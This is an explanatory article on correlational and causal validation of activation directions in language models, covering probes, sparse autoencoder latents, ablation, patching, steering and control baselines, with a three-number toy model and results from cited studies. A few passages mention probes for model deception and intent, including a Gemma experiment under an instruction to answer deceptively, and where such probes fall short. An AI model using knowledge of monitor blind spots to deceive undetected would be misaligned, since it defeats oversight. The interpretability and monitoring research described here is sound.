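# Correlational and causal validation of activation directions in neural networks

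## What it means to validate a direction in a model's activations

Researchers often describe what they find inside neural networks as directions, which are patterns of internal activity whose strength rises and falls with some property, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. To validate a direction is to collect evidence that researchers have labeled it correctly. There are two kinds of test, and a direction can pass either one and fail the other. In correlational validation, researchers check whether the direction's value predicts the property on data they didn't use to choose the direction. In causal validation, they change the network's internal activity along the direction and check whether the output changes in the way claimed.

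### Activations, directions and probes

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Later layers can use anything that earlier layers added, but they can also leave it unused, and much of what follows depends on that possibility.

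*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) looked for the birth years of named people in the activations of Llama-2-7B, an open model. Each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a unit vector in this space, and an activation's value along it is the dot product of the two. A single neuron is the special case of a direction in which all the numbers but one are zero. Researchers have largely moved away from studying single neurons because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

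Researchers find directions in a few standard ways. They can train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier or regression, to predict a property from activations, and the probe's weights define a direction. They can also take the difference of means, which is the average activation of examples with the property minus the average of examples without it. A third method is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called an SAE latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token.

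With a dictionary of that size, the main decision is which latents to test. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) worked with 16,384 latents for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and some of their tests concerned only 16 of them. A common way to make such a short list is to keep the latents that track the property best, or those whose directions are closest to that of a successful probe. The direction found with a single probe may also change with the label, the token position, the method of construction and the component of the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a study of whether activations register that a piece of reasoning is correct, indexes every candidate direction by these four choices.

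### What the label describes

The label that a probe predicts may describe the input, such as whether a sentence is true, what part of speech a word has, or when a person was born. These facts do not depend on the model. A label may instead describe the output, such as whether the model refuses or answers correctly. It may also describe a state that researchers attribute to the model, such as a belief or an intention to deceive, which they cannot look up in the input or output text.

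When a model answers well, labels for the input and for the output tend to coincide, and the data then cannot distinguish a direction for one from a direction for the other. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a case in which the two labels were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether conclusions were valid, and it answered YES on all 1,200 trials of a balanced set. A probe on its activations at the answer token still separated valid from invalid items with an AUC of 0.964 (the chance that a random valid item scores higher than a random invalid one). A probe for the model's answer could not have been trained on those trials, since the answer never varied. The constant answer does not prove that the validity signal has no effect on the output, because the signal might change the model's confidence in YES without changing its answer.

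Directions labeled as mental states, such as intent or belief, need the most care. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) uses an "intent" probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, and a "belief" probe at the boundary between the model's reasoning and its answer. On the belief scale, 0 is the average of a set of deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average of honest ones. The score therefore measures resemblance to those examples, and treating that resemblance as belief is an interpretation that cannot be checked with the probe.

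Some labels for a model's internal states may largely reflect its input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined labels for "belief dominance", which are meant to record which of two conflicting beliefs prevails in a model. Linear probes given only the entities' embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before it processes any context, predicted these labels at least as well as the models did. A model that predicts such a label correctly may be responding to how common the names are, without access to its own state.

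### Two questions and three interventions

One can ask whether a direction predicts what its label describes and, separately, whether the model uses the direction. A model uses a direction when naturally occurring variation along it contributes to the output.

Neuroscientists made this distinction earlier. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) hold that a pattern of brain activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoder that predicts the stimulus from the activity shows only that the information is present in a format the decoder can exploit. For language models, Harding (2023) also treats information and use as separate conditions, and adds that the pattern must be capable, at least in principle, of misrepresenting its object. *Representation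 in large language models* (2025) restates these criteria. Barez and colleagues include both information and use in their definition of a "feature", whose activation must be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

Observing activations can show whether a direction predicts a property, but testing whether the model uses the direction requires intervention, which means changing an activation while the model runs and recording the effect on the output. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction or sets that component to a fixed reference value. Patching replaces part or all of an activation with its value from a run on another input. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation.

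### A model with three numbers

A model small enough to check by hand shows how the two questions can receive different answers. Let the property z be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The activation consists of three numbers:

- h1 always equals z.
- h2 equals z on nine prompts in ten and −z on the tenth.
- h3 is 0 on every prompt.

The model computes

output = h2 + 2·h3

and its answer is the sign of the output. Since h3 is always 0, the answer is simply the sign of h2, and it matches z 90% of the time.

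A researcher who could use only one of the three numbers to predict z would choose h1, which is right on every prompt. h2 is right on 90% of them, and h3 never changes, so it does no better than chance. But setting h1 to zero has no effect on any prompt, because h1 does not appear in the formula. Setting h2 to zero makes the output 0 on every prompt, and since 0 has no sign, the model gives no answer. Although h3 does not predict z, adding 1 to it raises the output by 2, which turns −1 into +1 and +1 into +3, so the model answers + on every prompt.

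Better statistics would not have corrected the choice of h1. Because h1 predicts z perfectly on every new prompt, it would also pass a test on held-out data. A least-squares probe fitted to all three numbers gives h1 a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, with no error. The difference of means also gives some weight to h2. It is (2, 1.6, 0), since h2 averages +0.8 when z is +1 and −0.8 when z is −1. Steering along that direction would change the output only through its h2 component, because the larger h1 component has no effect.

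Suppose the label is the model's answer instead of z. h2 matches the answer on every prompt and h1 matches it on only nine in ten, so the same selection procedure picks h2, the number that produces the answer. Changing the label was enough for selection by prediction to find the cause in this example, but it is not always enough. If the activation also contained a copy of h2 that the formula did not use, that copy would predict the answer exactly as well as h2 does.

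### Necessity, sufficiency and use

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Let M be a number that measures the behaviour, averaged over prompts. Then

necessity = 1 − M(component set to a reference value) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else set to reference values) / M(intact model)

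In the three-number model, M is the output multiplied by the original answer, and the reference value is 0. Before any intervention, M is 1 on every prompt. Zeroing h2 reduces M to 0, so h2 has a necessity of 1. Zeroing only h1 and h3 leaves M at 1, so h2 also has a sufficiency of 1. h1 and h3 score 0 on both measures.

The two scores often differ in larger networks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with logic gates. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not tests what is sufficient to restore it, and copying in the opposite direction tests what is necessary to maintain it. If the output requires both A and B, corrupting either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting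 only one has no effect. Running only one of the two tests can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

With this kind of redundancy, a model can use a direction without needing it to reach the same answer. Suppose the three-number model has a fourth number, h4, that always equals h2, and the output is h2 + h4 + 2·h3. The model still uses h2, which supplies half of every output, but zeroing h2 changes none of the answers. The necessity of h2 therefore depends on the measure used. It is one half when measured on the size of the output and zero when measured on the answer alone.

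Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that start supplying a name only after an experimenter ablates the heads that normally supply it. The compensation is usually partial, and they cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues. If ablating a direction has no effect, this is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it, unless the experimenter has also looked for the same information elsewhere in the model.

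h3 shows the opposite gap, between being able to change the output and being in use. Steering along h3 flips answers. Yet h3 is 0 on every prompt, so it has no natural variation to contribute, and it cannot explain why the model answers + to one prompt and − to another. Patching makes this visible, because copying h3 from any other prompt replaces 0 with 0. The value 1 that steering introduced is one that no prompt ever produces. What the steering experiment established is that a route runs from h3 to the output, and evidence that anything passes along that route in ordinary operation has to come from elsewhere.

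Because each test can miss different problems, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the evidence for a mechanism as strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

### Predictive or not, causal or not

Combining the answers to the two questions gives four cases. In this table, "causal" means only that some intervention along the direction changes the answer. h2 is the only number in the table that is also in use.

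| | Causal | Not causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts z** | h2 | h1 |
| **Does not predict z** | h3 | A random number that the formula leaves out |

Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue transcripts of the board game Othello, is the standard example of a representation that behaves like h2. Probes recover the state of the board from its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers can then edit an activation so that the probe decodes a board with one square changed, while the transcript stays the same. If the network's predicted moves shift towards those that are legal on the edited board, the network is using the board information that the probe found. This is stronger evidence than a change in output alone, because the rules of the game determine in advance what the change should be.

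Emneby and colleagues found a close counterpart of h1. They studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, where the probability of each hidden state can be calculated exactly from the tokens so far. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered these probabilities with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The data contained every sequence of up to eight tokens, so the result did not depend on sampling. But when they steered along the probe's directions, the network's predictions had an error of 0.214 relative to their targets, more than a hundred times the error for directions selected for their causal effect.

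*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar contrast in BERT, an older language model from Google. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing the 36 directions that carried this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. A probe could also decode coarse part of speech well, but removing that information cut word accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

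The same experiments give a reason to be wary of effects like that of h3. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 random directions from activations of 768 numbers, the same number of directions as in their test of grammatical dependencies, and word accuracy fell from 94% to 12%. An intervention can badly disturb a model without providing evidence about the label the experimenter had in mind, so any causal claim needs a random-direction control, which applies the same intervention to equally many random directions.

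Calling a direction "not causal" is a judgement about the size of its effect relative to a control, and some directions have intermediate effects. Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of 16 latents while Gemma judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. Ablating latents that aligned with a truth probe, but to which the model's output was not especially sensitive, flipped the True/False answer on 6% of statements, compared with 1% for random latents and 13% for latents that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity.

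Validation also applies only to the place and kind of intervention tested. Elazar and colleagues removed information at BERT's last layer, and they suggest that the model may have processed phrase boundaries earlier. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a difference-of-means direction that separated experimental conditions in a study of risk-taking but gave no robust control when used for steering. The steering was tested in one model, at one layer and only on the final token, and the paper limits its negative result to that configuration.

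## Choosing directions by how well they predict a property

Researchers label a set of examples for the property, run the model on each one, and record its activation at a chosen layer and token position. They then score each candidate direction by how well it predicts the property, keep the candidates above a cut-off, and test those on examples not used in the selection. The procedure doesn't require intervening on the model, so it takes little enough compute to apply to tens of thousands of SAE latents.

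### Scoring a direction

The difference of means takes the least calculation. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, calculated it from 50 texts that showed a concept, such as the use of emojis, and 50 that did not. If h₊ and h₋ are the average activations of the two groups, the result is

v = h₊ − h₋

They also trained a logistic-regression probe on the same kind of data. The probe turns an activation h into a probability,

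p(h) = σ(w·h), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and many versions add a constant to w·h. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the loss

L(w) = −(1/K) Σ [c·log p(h) + (1 − c)·log(1 − p(h))]

The sum runs over the K examples, and c is 1 for an example with the property and 0 for one without. Both v and w are directions once scaled to length 1, but they usually differ. The difference of means includes every component whose average differs between the two groups. A probe gives weight to a component only if it improves the prediction beyond what the other components provide. This is why the probe in the three-number model gave h2 no weight, although the difference of means included it.

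With 100 examples and activations of several thousand numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate the training examples under almost any labelling, even a random one, so a perfect training score is worthless as evidence. When the probe can separate the examples perfectly, the loss also has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on the size of the weights.

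An SAE latent already has a direction, so researchers score its strength instead. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, used the Pearson correlation

r_i = Cov(z_i, y) / √(Var(z_i)·Var(y))

where z_i is the strength of latent i and y is a score for the model's answer. When an answer ran to several tokens, they took the latent's highest strength over those tokens. One version of their method keeps the most positively correlated latent in each layer. They use the correlation only to nominate candidates, which they then test by steering.

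For a label with two values, Cohen's d is a common alternative. It is the difference between a latent's average strength in the two groups, divided by their pooled standard deviation. When the groups are large and equal in size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so r and d rank latents in the same order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked latents by d, then repeated one of their experiments with the AUC and with the frequency ratio, which compares how often a latent is active in each group. All three scores selected largely the same latents.

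The cut-off has to allow for the number of candidates. If 16,384 latents were pure noise, the best would typically still correlate with the label at about 0.4 across 100 examples, and about 0.04 across 10,000. Ma and colleagues therefore corrected their significance test for the number of latents. They also required a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6, and kept the 100 highest-ranked latents that passed.

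### Choosing a few latents together

Scoring latents one at a time can produce a list of near-copies of one signal. L1-penalised regression chooses them jointly. It takes the strengths of all the latents as inputs and minimises

L(w) + λ Σ |w_i|

A latent's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce L faster than the penalty grows. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer latents in the set. Once the set includes one latent that carries a signal, adding a near-copy would reduce L only slightly further, so the near-copy usually stays out.

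Chance can determine which of the two near-copies is selected. Suppose latents A and B correlate with each other at 0.99, and with the label at 0.60 and 0.59. If we simplify the arithmetic by replacing the logistic loss with squared error, almost every λ that selects anything gives all the weight to A. In another sample of a hundred examples, the two correlations with the label could easily come out in the opposite order, and B would then get all the weight. The accuracy would hardly change, so it would not reveal that the selected set had changed. If A and B were exact copies, any division of the weight between them would give the same loss and the same penalty. A penalty on squared weights would divide the weight equally, but it would also leave almost every latent in the model with some weight.

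A latent's absence from a sparse set is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the information. Researchers can repeat the selection on resampled data and report how often each latent appears, but this measures only sampling noise. The choice of dataset can matter more. When Ma and colleagues ranked latents on two collections of reasoning text, the two top-100 lists had 11 to 32 latents in common, depending on the model and layer.

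Researchers can also rank latents by gradients or by the effect of intervening on them, which requires running the rest of the model.

### Held-out data, shifted data and shuffled labels

Held-out examples show whether a probe has learned a pattern or memorised its training set. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes 1,272 probes, all small two-layer neural networks. On the training data, 591 of them almost always ranked the correct answer in their top ten. Only 165 of those 591 still did so for at least half of the test examples, and the other 426 did so for fewer than one in ten.

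A random train-test split can be too lenient if related examples land on both sides. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested most of its probes on prompts that shared no noun, name pair or number pair with the training prompts. Data from a different source is a harder test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work on BERT neurons whose apparent meanings turned out to be artefacts of a single dataset.

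Researchers can check the procedure itself by shuffling the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly permutes the training labels, leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, and retrains the probe. Accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something other than the link between activations and labels is producing the score, such as test examples that have leaked into training. When the procedure includes choosing latents, that choice has to be repeated with the shuffled labels too, or the control will miss any overfitting in that step.

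Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words in the text, so a direction that only detects a word correlated with the label will pass this control. A classifier that sees only the text can reveal this problem. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe's accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.669 for always guessing the more common answer. A classifier that saw only the last token before the verb reached 0.847, so about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing could be obtained from that token alone. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences.

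### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by recognising individual words and memorising a label for each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the usual set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined

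selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe can also fit random tags well, its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech.

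Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that the probe uses their identity as a shortcut.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are fairly trivial because giving every word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity is a better guide for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing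 different models.

Control tasks also require a unit that recurs across examples and can be given a random label. The choice of unit is less obvious for properties of whole sentences, such as truth, than for properties of words. In their singular-or-plural test, Wang and colleagues assigned random labels according to the last token before the verb. A researcher probing for truth might assign them to the people or places that the statements mention.

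### The same probe on an untrained network

Even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input. To find out how much of a probe's success is due to the network's training, researchers run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture.

Linear probes sometimes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied linear probes to a network that generates molecules, using 32,054 molecules as inputs. The probes scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and training improved no property's score by more than 0.036. The paper concludes that the scores reflect the network's design and the way it receives the molecules, and are not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

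The difference in probe accuracy between trained and untrained layers can vary by property within one model. Hewitt and Liang left the recurrent layers above ELMo's word embeddings untrained. For part of speech, a linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained layers and 96.6% on the trained second layer. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, accuracy was 79.9% with the untrained layers and 89.7% with the trained first layer.

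The control is just as relevant to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on random models still produced interpretable latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses in a dead fish to social situations.

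If a property can be predicted equally well from trained and untrained networks, researchers can't conclude that training made it decodable. But the trained model may still use the property, because a model can learn to use information that is already easy to decode from its input.

### A test of SAE "reasoning features"

Several research groups had labelled SAE latents as reasoning features because the latents activated more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues asked whether such latents respond to reasoning or to the phrases that often accompany it. They compared 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning collections with 1,000 ordinary web texts, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text.

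Ma and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect latents for phrases. In a simplified model of sparse coding, the L1 penalty shrinks every component of an activation by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a recurring cue such as "wait" has size 1, while the rest of the reasoning signal has the same total energy (squared length) spread over 100 directions, typically about 0.1 in each. If the penalty removes 0.25 from every component, the cue keeps three quarters of its size and the rest keeps about 0.2% of its energy. They offer this only as motivation, since the model doesn't describe how SAEs train.

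In their first experiment, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that most strongly activated each of the top 100 latents. They then compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 into which they had inserted some of these, for example by putting three tokens at the start. They tried eight ways of inserting them and classified each latent by the largest of the eight effects. A latent failed if its strength rose by a d of at least 0.2, and they called it "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8.

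For each latent that passed, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what it detected and wrote two kinds of counterexamples. The first were texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the latent, and these counted if its activation reached half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second were paraphrases of reasoning that were meant to leave the latent inactive, and these counted if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature.

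| Configurations | Failed token insertion | Token-driven | Survivors examined | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14) | 45–90% | 23–66% | 248 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2) | 67–83% | 26–37% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B (4) | 43–56% | 1–8% | 80 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ranked by other scores (2) | 95–96% | 59–65% | 9 | 0 |

The 45–90% range in Ma and colleagues' summary covers the 14 main configurations and includes weak effects. Few latents in the Gemma-2 models responded strongly to the inserted tokens, so the problem is much less severe in some models than in others.

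Averages can also exaggerate how closely inserting a few tokens reproduces the effect of reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the average strength of the 100 latents was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure insertion closed only about a third of the gap.

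One latent in Gemma-3-4B responded to reasoning that began with a purpose and continued with "first" and "then". In the counterexamples, it also responded to advice for hikers crossing a mountain pass, but not to a paraphrase about image captioning that avoided this construction.

The zeros in the last column still call for some caution, because advice on what hikers must do first and next is arguably a kind of planning, and some paraphrases read more like summaries of an argument than the argument itself. The procedure also doesn't run the same search on latents whose meaning is undisputed, so it is unclear how often a thorough search would find counterexamples for those too.

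Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers select by contrast and interpret as having one meaning. They don't rule out latents that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning information spread over many latents or encoded nonlinearly. They recommend treating a contrast between two sets of text as a hypothesis to test.

Both experiments changed the text that the model read, so they tested what a latent responds to but not how the model uses it. A latent that detects "wait" is mislabeled if researchers call it a reasoning feature, but it might still affect whether the model reconsiders an answer.

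In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top latents in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, and reported minimal changes or lower accuracy. For one latent, accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. The experiment had no random-direction control, so the drop may not be specific to reasoning.

### What a direction that passes has established

If a direction passes all these controls, a simple decoder can read the property from the activation at the tested layer and position, including on new examples and the kinds of shifted data the researchers tried. The surface cues they checked, memorised word labels and the untrained network don't explain this result. The researchers can therefore say that training made the property easier to decode at that point in the model, and they may be justified in using the direction as a predictor on similar data.

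Predicting a property accurately from a direction doesn't show that the model uses the direction. He et al. found an example in Pythia-1B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, linear probes could read from the final activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's answers didn't yet reflect it. After "The keys to the cabinet", the checkpoint at step 1,000 preferred "is" to "are". When He et al. applied the output weights from the end of training to the same activation, the preference switched to "are".

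## Why predictive strength does not fix causal effect

A probe's weights depend on a dataset of activations and labels, but the effect of changing an activation depends on what the later layers compute from it. Two networks could produce the same activations and answers on every prompt in the dataset and still respond differently to an intervention. A probe trained on that dataset would be the same for both, so its weights can't be used to tell the two networks apart.

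### Covariance and gradients

Let h be an activation and y a label, both measured from their averages. A least-squares probe has the weights w that minimise the average of (y − w·h)². Expanding the square gives

average error = Var(y) − 2w·b + wᵀCw

Here b lists the covariance of each number in h with the label, and C is the matrix of covariances between the numbers themselves. The error is smallest where Cw = b, so if C has an inverse,

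w = C⁻¹b

To find the direction to which the output is most sensitive, let f(h) be the output and g(h) its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each number in h changes. Adding a small multiple ε of a unit vector u changes the output by about ε(u·g(h)). The average square of this change is

ε²·uᵀGu, where G is the average of g(h)g(h)ᵀ

The unit vector that makes this largest is the top eigenvector of G. The label doesn't appear in G, and the gradient doesn't appear in C or b.

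In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) use these formulas to argue that the direction that best predicts a property will usually differ from the direction with the greatest causal effect. The two directions coincide only if C⁻¹b is the top eigenvector of G, and Fadnavis et al. see no structural reason for deep networks to satisfy this condition. They present G as an approximation to the effect of ablation. But the size of an ablation also depends on the activation's component along u, which G leaves out, so the formula fits a push of fixed size better.

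Their argument is strongest for labels that describe the input. If the label is the model's own output, b depends on f, and the two directions can coincide. For example, if the output is linear, f(h) = g·h, its gradient is g everywhere and b = Cg. The probe's weights are then exactly g, which is also the top eigenvector of G. If the activations are Gaussian, Stein's lemma extends part of this to nonlinear outputs by showing that the probe's weights equal the average gradient.

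Even the average gradient can miss the most sensitive direction. If p and q are independent standard Gaussian variables and the output is p + q², the slope with respect to q is 2q, which averages zero. A least-squares probe for the output therefore gives p a weight of 1 and q a weight of 0. Yet the average squared slope is 1 for p and 4 for q, so a small push along q usually changes the output more than an equal push along p.

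In the three-number model, the output is h2 + 2·h3, and its gradient is (0, 1, 2) on every prompt. The least-squares probe for z has weights (1, 0, 0), at a right angle to the gradient. A probe that predicts the output instead has weights of 0 and 1 on h1 and h2, which match the gradient. Its weight on h3 could be anything, because h3 is always 0 and C therefore has no inverse. The output is most sensitive to changes in a direction that is mostly h3, even though h3 stays at 0 on every prompt.

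In a real model, a right angle between two directions is unremarkable. For activations of 2,304 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Fadnavis and colleagues therefore compare their angles with those between random subspaces. In their work on calendar dates in Gemma 2 2B, they computed gradients directly and compared them with a four-dimensional subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns where to intervene by optimising the effect on the output. The average angle between the gradient and DAS subspaces was 85.3 degrees, about 2.3 degrees smaller than expected by chance, so the gradients align only slightly with the directions that matter causally. The angle between the gradient subspace and the probe's subspace was 88.9 degrees, no different from chance.

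### Defining the effect of an intervention

A question about a direction's causal effect has no single answer until someone specifies the intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, start from this point. They write H for the activations at one layer, at every token position after the first, and F(H) for the output, which in their experiments is the log-probability of the task's answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. Its attribution is

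α = average of Δ(H)·∇F(H)

where ∇F is the gradient of F. This is the effect that the intervention would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate throughout the edit. For steering, the edit is a fixed multiple of a direction. For zero-ablation of an SAE latent, the edit subtracts the latent's contribution at each position, so it is large where the latent is strongly active and zero where it is inactive.

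For h3 in the three-number model, adding 1 has an attribution of 2, while ablation has an attribution of 0 because there is nothing to remove. Attribution also depends on the choice of output. Ablating h2 lowers the output by 1 on half of the prompts and raises it by 1 on the other half, so the average effect is zero even though the ablation destroys every answer. Multiplying the output by the sign of the original answer makes the attribution −1. Guo and colleagues use the answer's log-probability, which has a similar effect because a fall always means less support for that answer.

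Computing an attribution takes one backward pass per prompt. Researchers already use attributions to estimate the effects of many interventions without running each one, a method called attribution patching. Guo and colleagues instead use attributions as a standard for judging what correlations and probes can reveal.

### What the observed activations leave open

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns edits that move activations in ways the data never do. Take the differences between all pairs of observed activations, and let V be the space that these differences span. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and any observed activation x₁. Now compare the real output function with

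F′(x) = F(x) + t·ζ·(x − x₁)

where t can be any number. For an observed activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the extra term is zero and F′ gives the same output as F. Every correlation, difference of means and probe coefficient is also the same under both functions. But their gradients differ by tζ. If the average edit has a component along ζ, varying t can make the attribution any positive or negative number. The data therefore don't determine even the sign of the effect, unless researchers assume something further about the output function.

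h3 is the simplest case. Every formula of the form

output = h2 + t·h3

produces the same outputs on all natural prompts, because h3 is always 0. The true value of t is 2, and collecting more prompts from the same source would never reveal it.

If the output may be a nonlinear function of the activations, observations can also fail to determine the effect of an edit that stays within V. Suppose we add k(h1³ − h1) to the three-number model's formula. The extra term is 0 on every prompt because h1 is always +1 or −1, but its slope with respect to h1 is 2k at both values, so small changes to h1 would now change the output. Observational data could rule out this formula only with an assumption such as linearity, or with prompts that give h1 other values.

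Guo and colleagues grouped their evaluation prompts into strata, each with the same task, answer and length in tokens. Each stratum contained at most 11 prompts, so the observed differences spanned at most 10 dimensions. Across the four models they studied, a median of at least 99.9% of the length of the average steering edit lay outside this span, V. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a small sample doesn't show that natural text varies in so few dimensions, and V would grow with more prompts. The proposition applies to an edit only as long as some part of its average lies outside V, so it is a stronger objection to a direction chosen from a few dozen examples than to one chosen from a large and varied collection.

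### Three sources of disagreement

A probe coefficient doesn't specify an intervention, so Guo and colleagues first convert it into a prediction of an intervention's effect. They fit a linear probe that predicts the model's output from a summary of the activations, such as the activation's value along a latent's direction at the final token. They then multiply the probe's coefficient by the average change that the intervention makes to that summary. The product, ρ, is the probe-implied change in the output. The probe's target must be the model's output or a linear function of it, apart from noise. A coefficient for predicting whether a statement is true has different units, so the probe would need refitting.

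Their Theorem 1 states that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

This identity is exact, and gradients make every term computable.

The **Stein residual** arises when the slope that a probe fits across prompts differs from the output's slope at those prompts. Suppose the activation is a single number, equally often +1 and −1, and the output is its cube. The probe fits a line through the two observed points and gets a coefficient of 1, but the cube has a slope of 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1, ρ is 1 and α is 3, so the Stein residual is −2. The residual is zero if the output is linear or if the activations are Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix.

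The **omitted-variable term** arises because other numbers vary along with the one that the probe uses, while an intervention may change only that one. To see this in the three-number model, fit a probe that predicts the output from h1 alone. Since the natural output always equals h2, the coefficient is the covariance of h1 and h2 divided by the variance of h1:

coefficient = 0.8 / 1 = 0.8

The probe therefore implies that adding 1 to h1 will raise the output by 0.8. The true effect is 0. In the data, prompts on which h1 is one unit higher also have h2 higher by 0.8 on average, so the natural pattern of variation is (1, 0.8, 0). The edit is (1, 0, 0). Their difference is (0, 0.8, 0), and multiplying it by the gradient gives

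(0, 0.8, 0)·(0, 1, 2) = 0.8

This accounts for the whole gap. The Stein residual is zero because the output is linear, and the edit-gradient covariance is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

A probe on h2 alone has the correct coefficient, 1. h1 varies with h2, but the output doesn't depend on h1, so leaving it out doesn't bias the coefficient. A probe on h1 and h2 together also gives the correct effects, 0 and 1. In a language model, however, researchers would have to include every activation, at every token position, that affects the output and varies with the one they care about, and they usually have far fewer prompts than activations.

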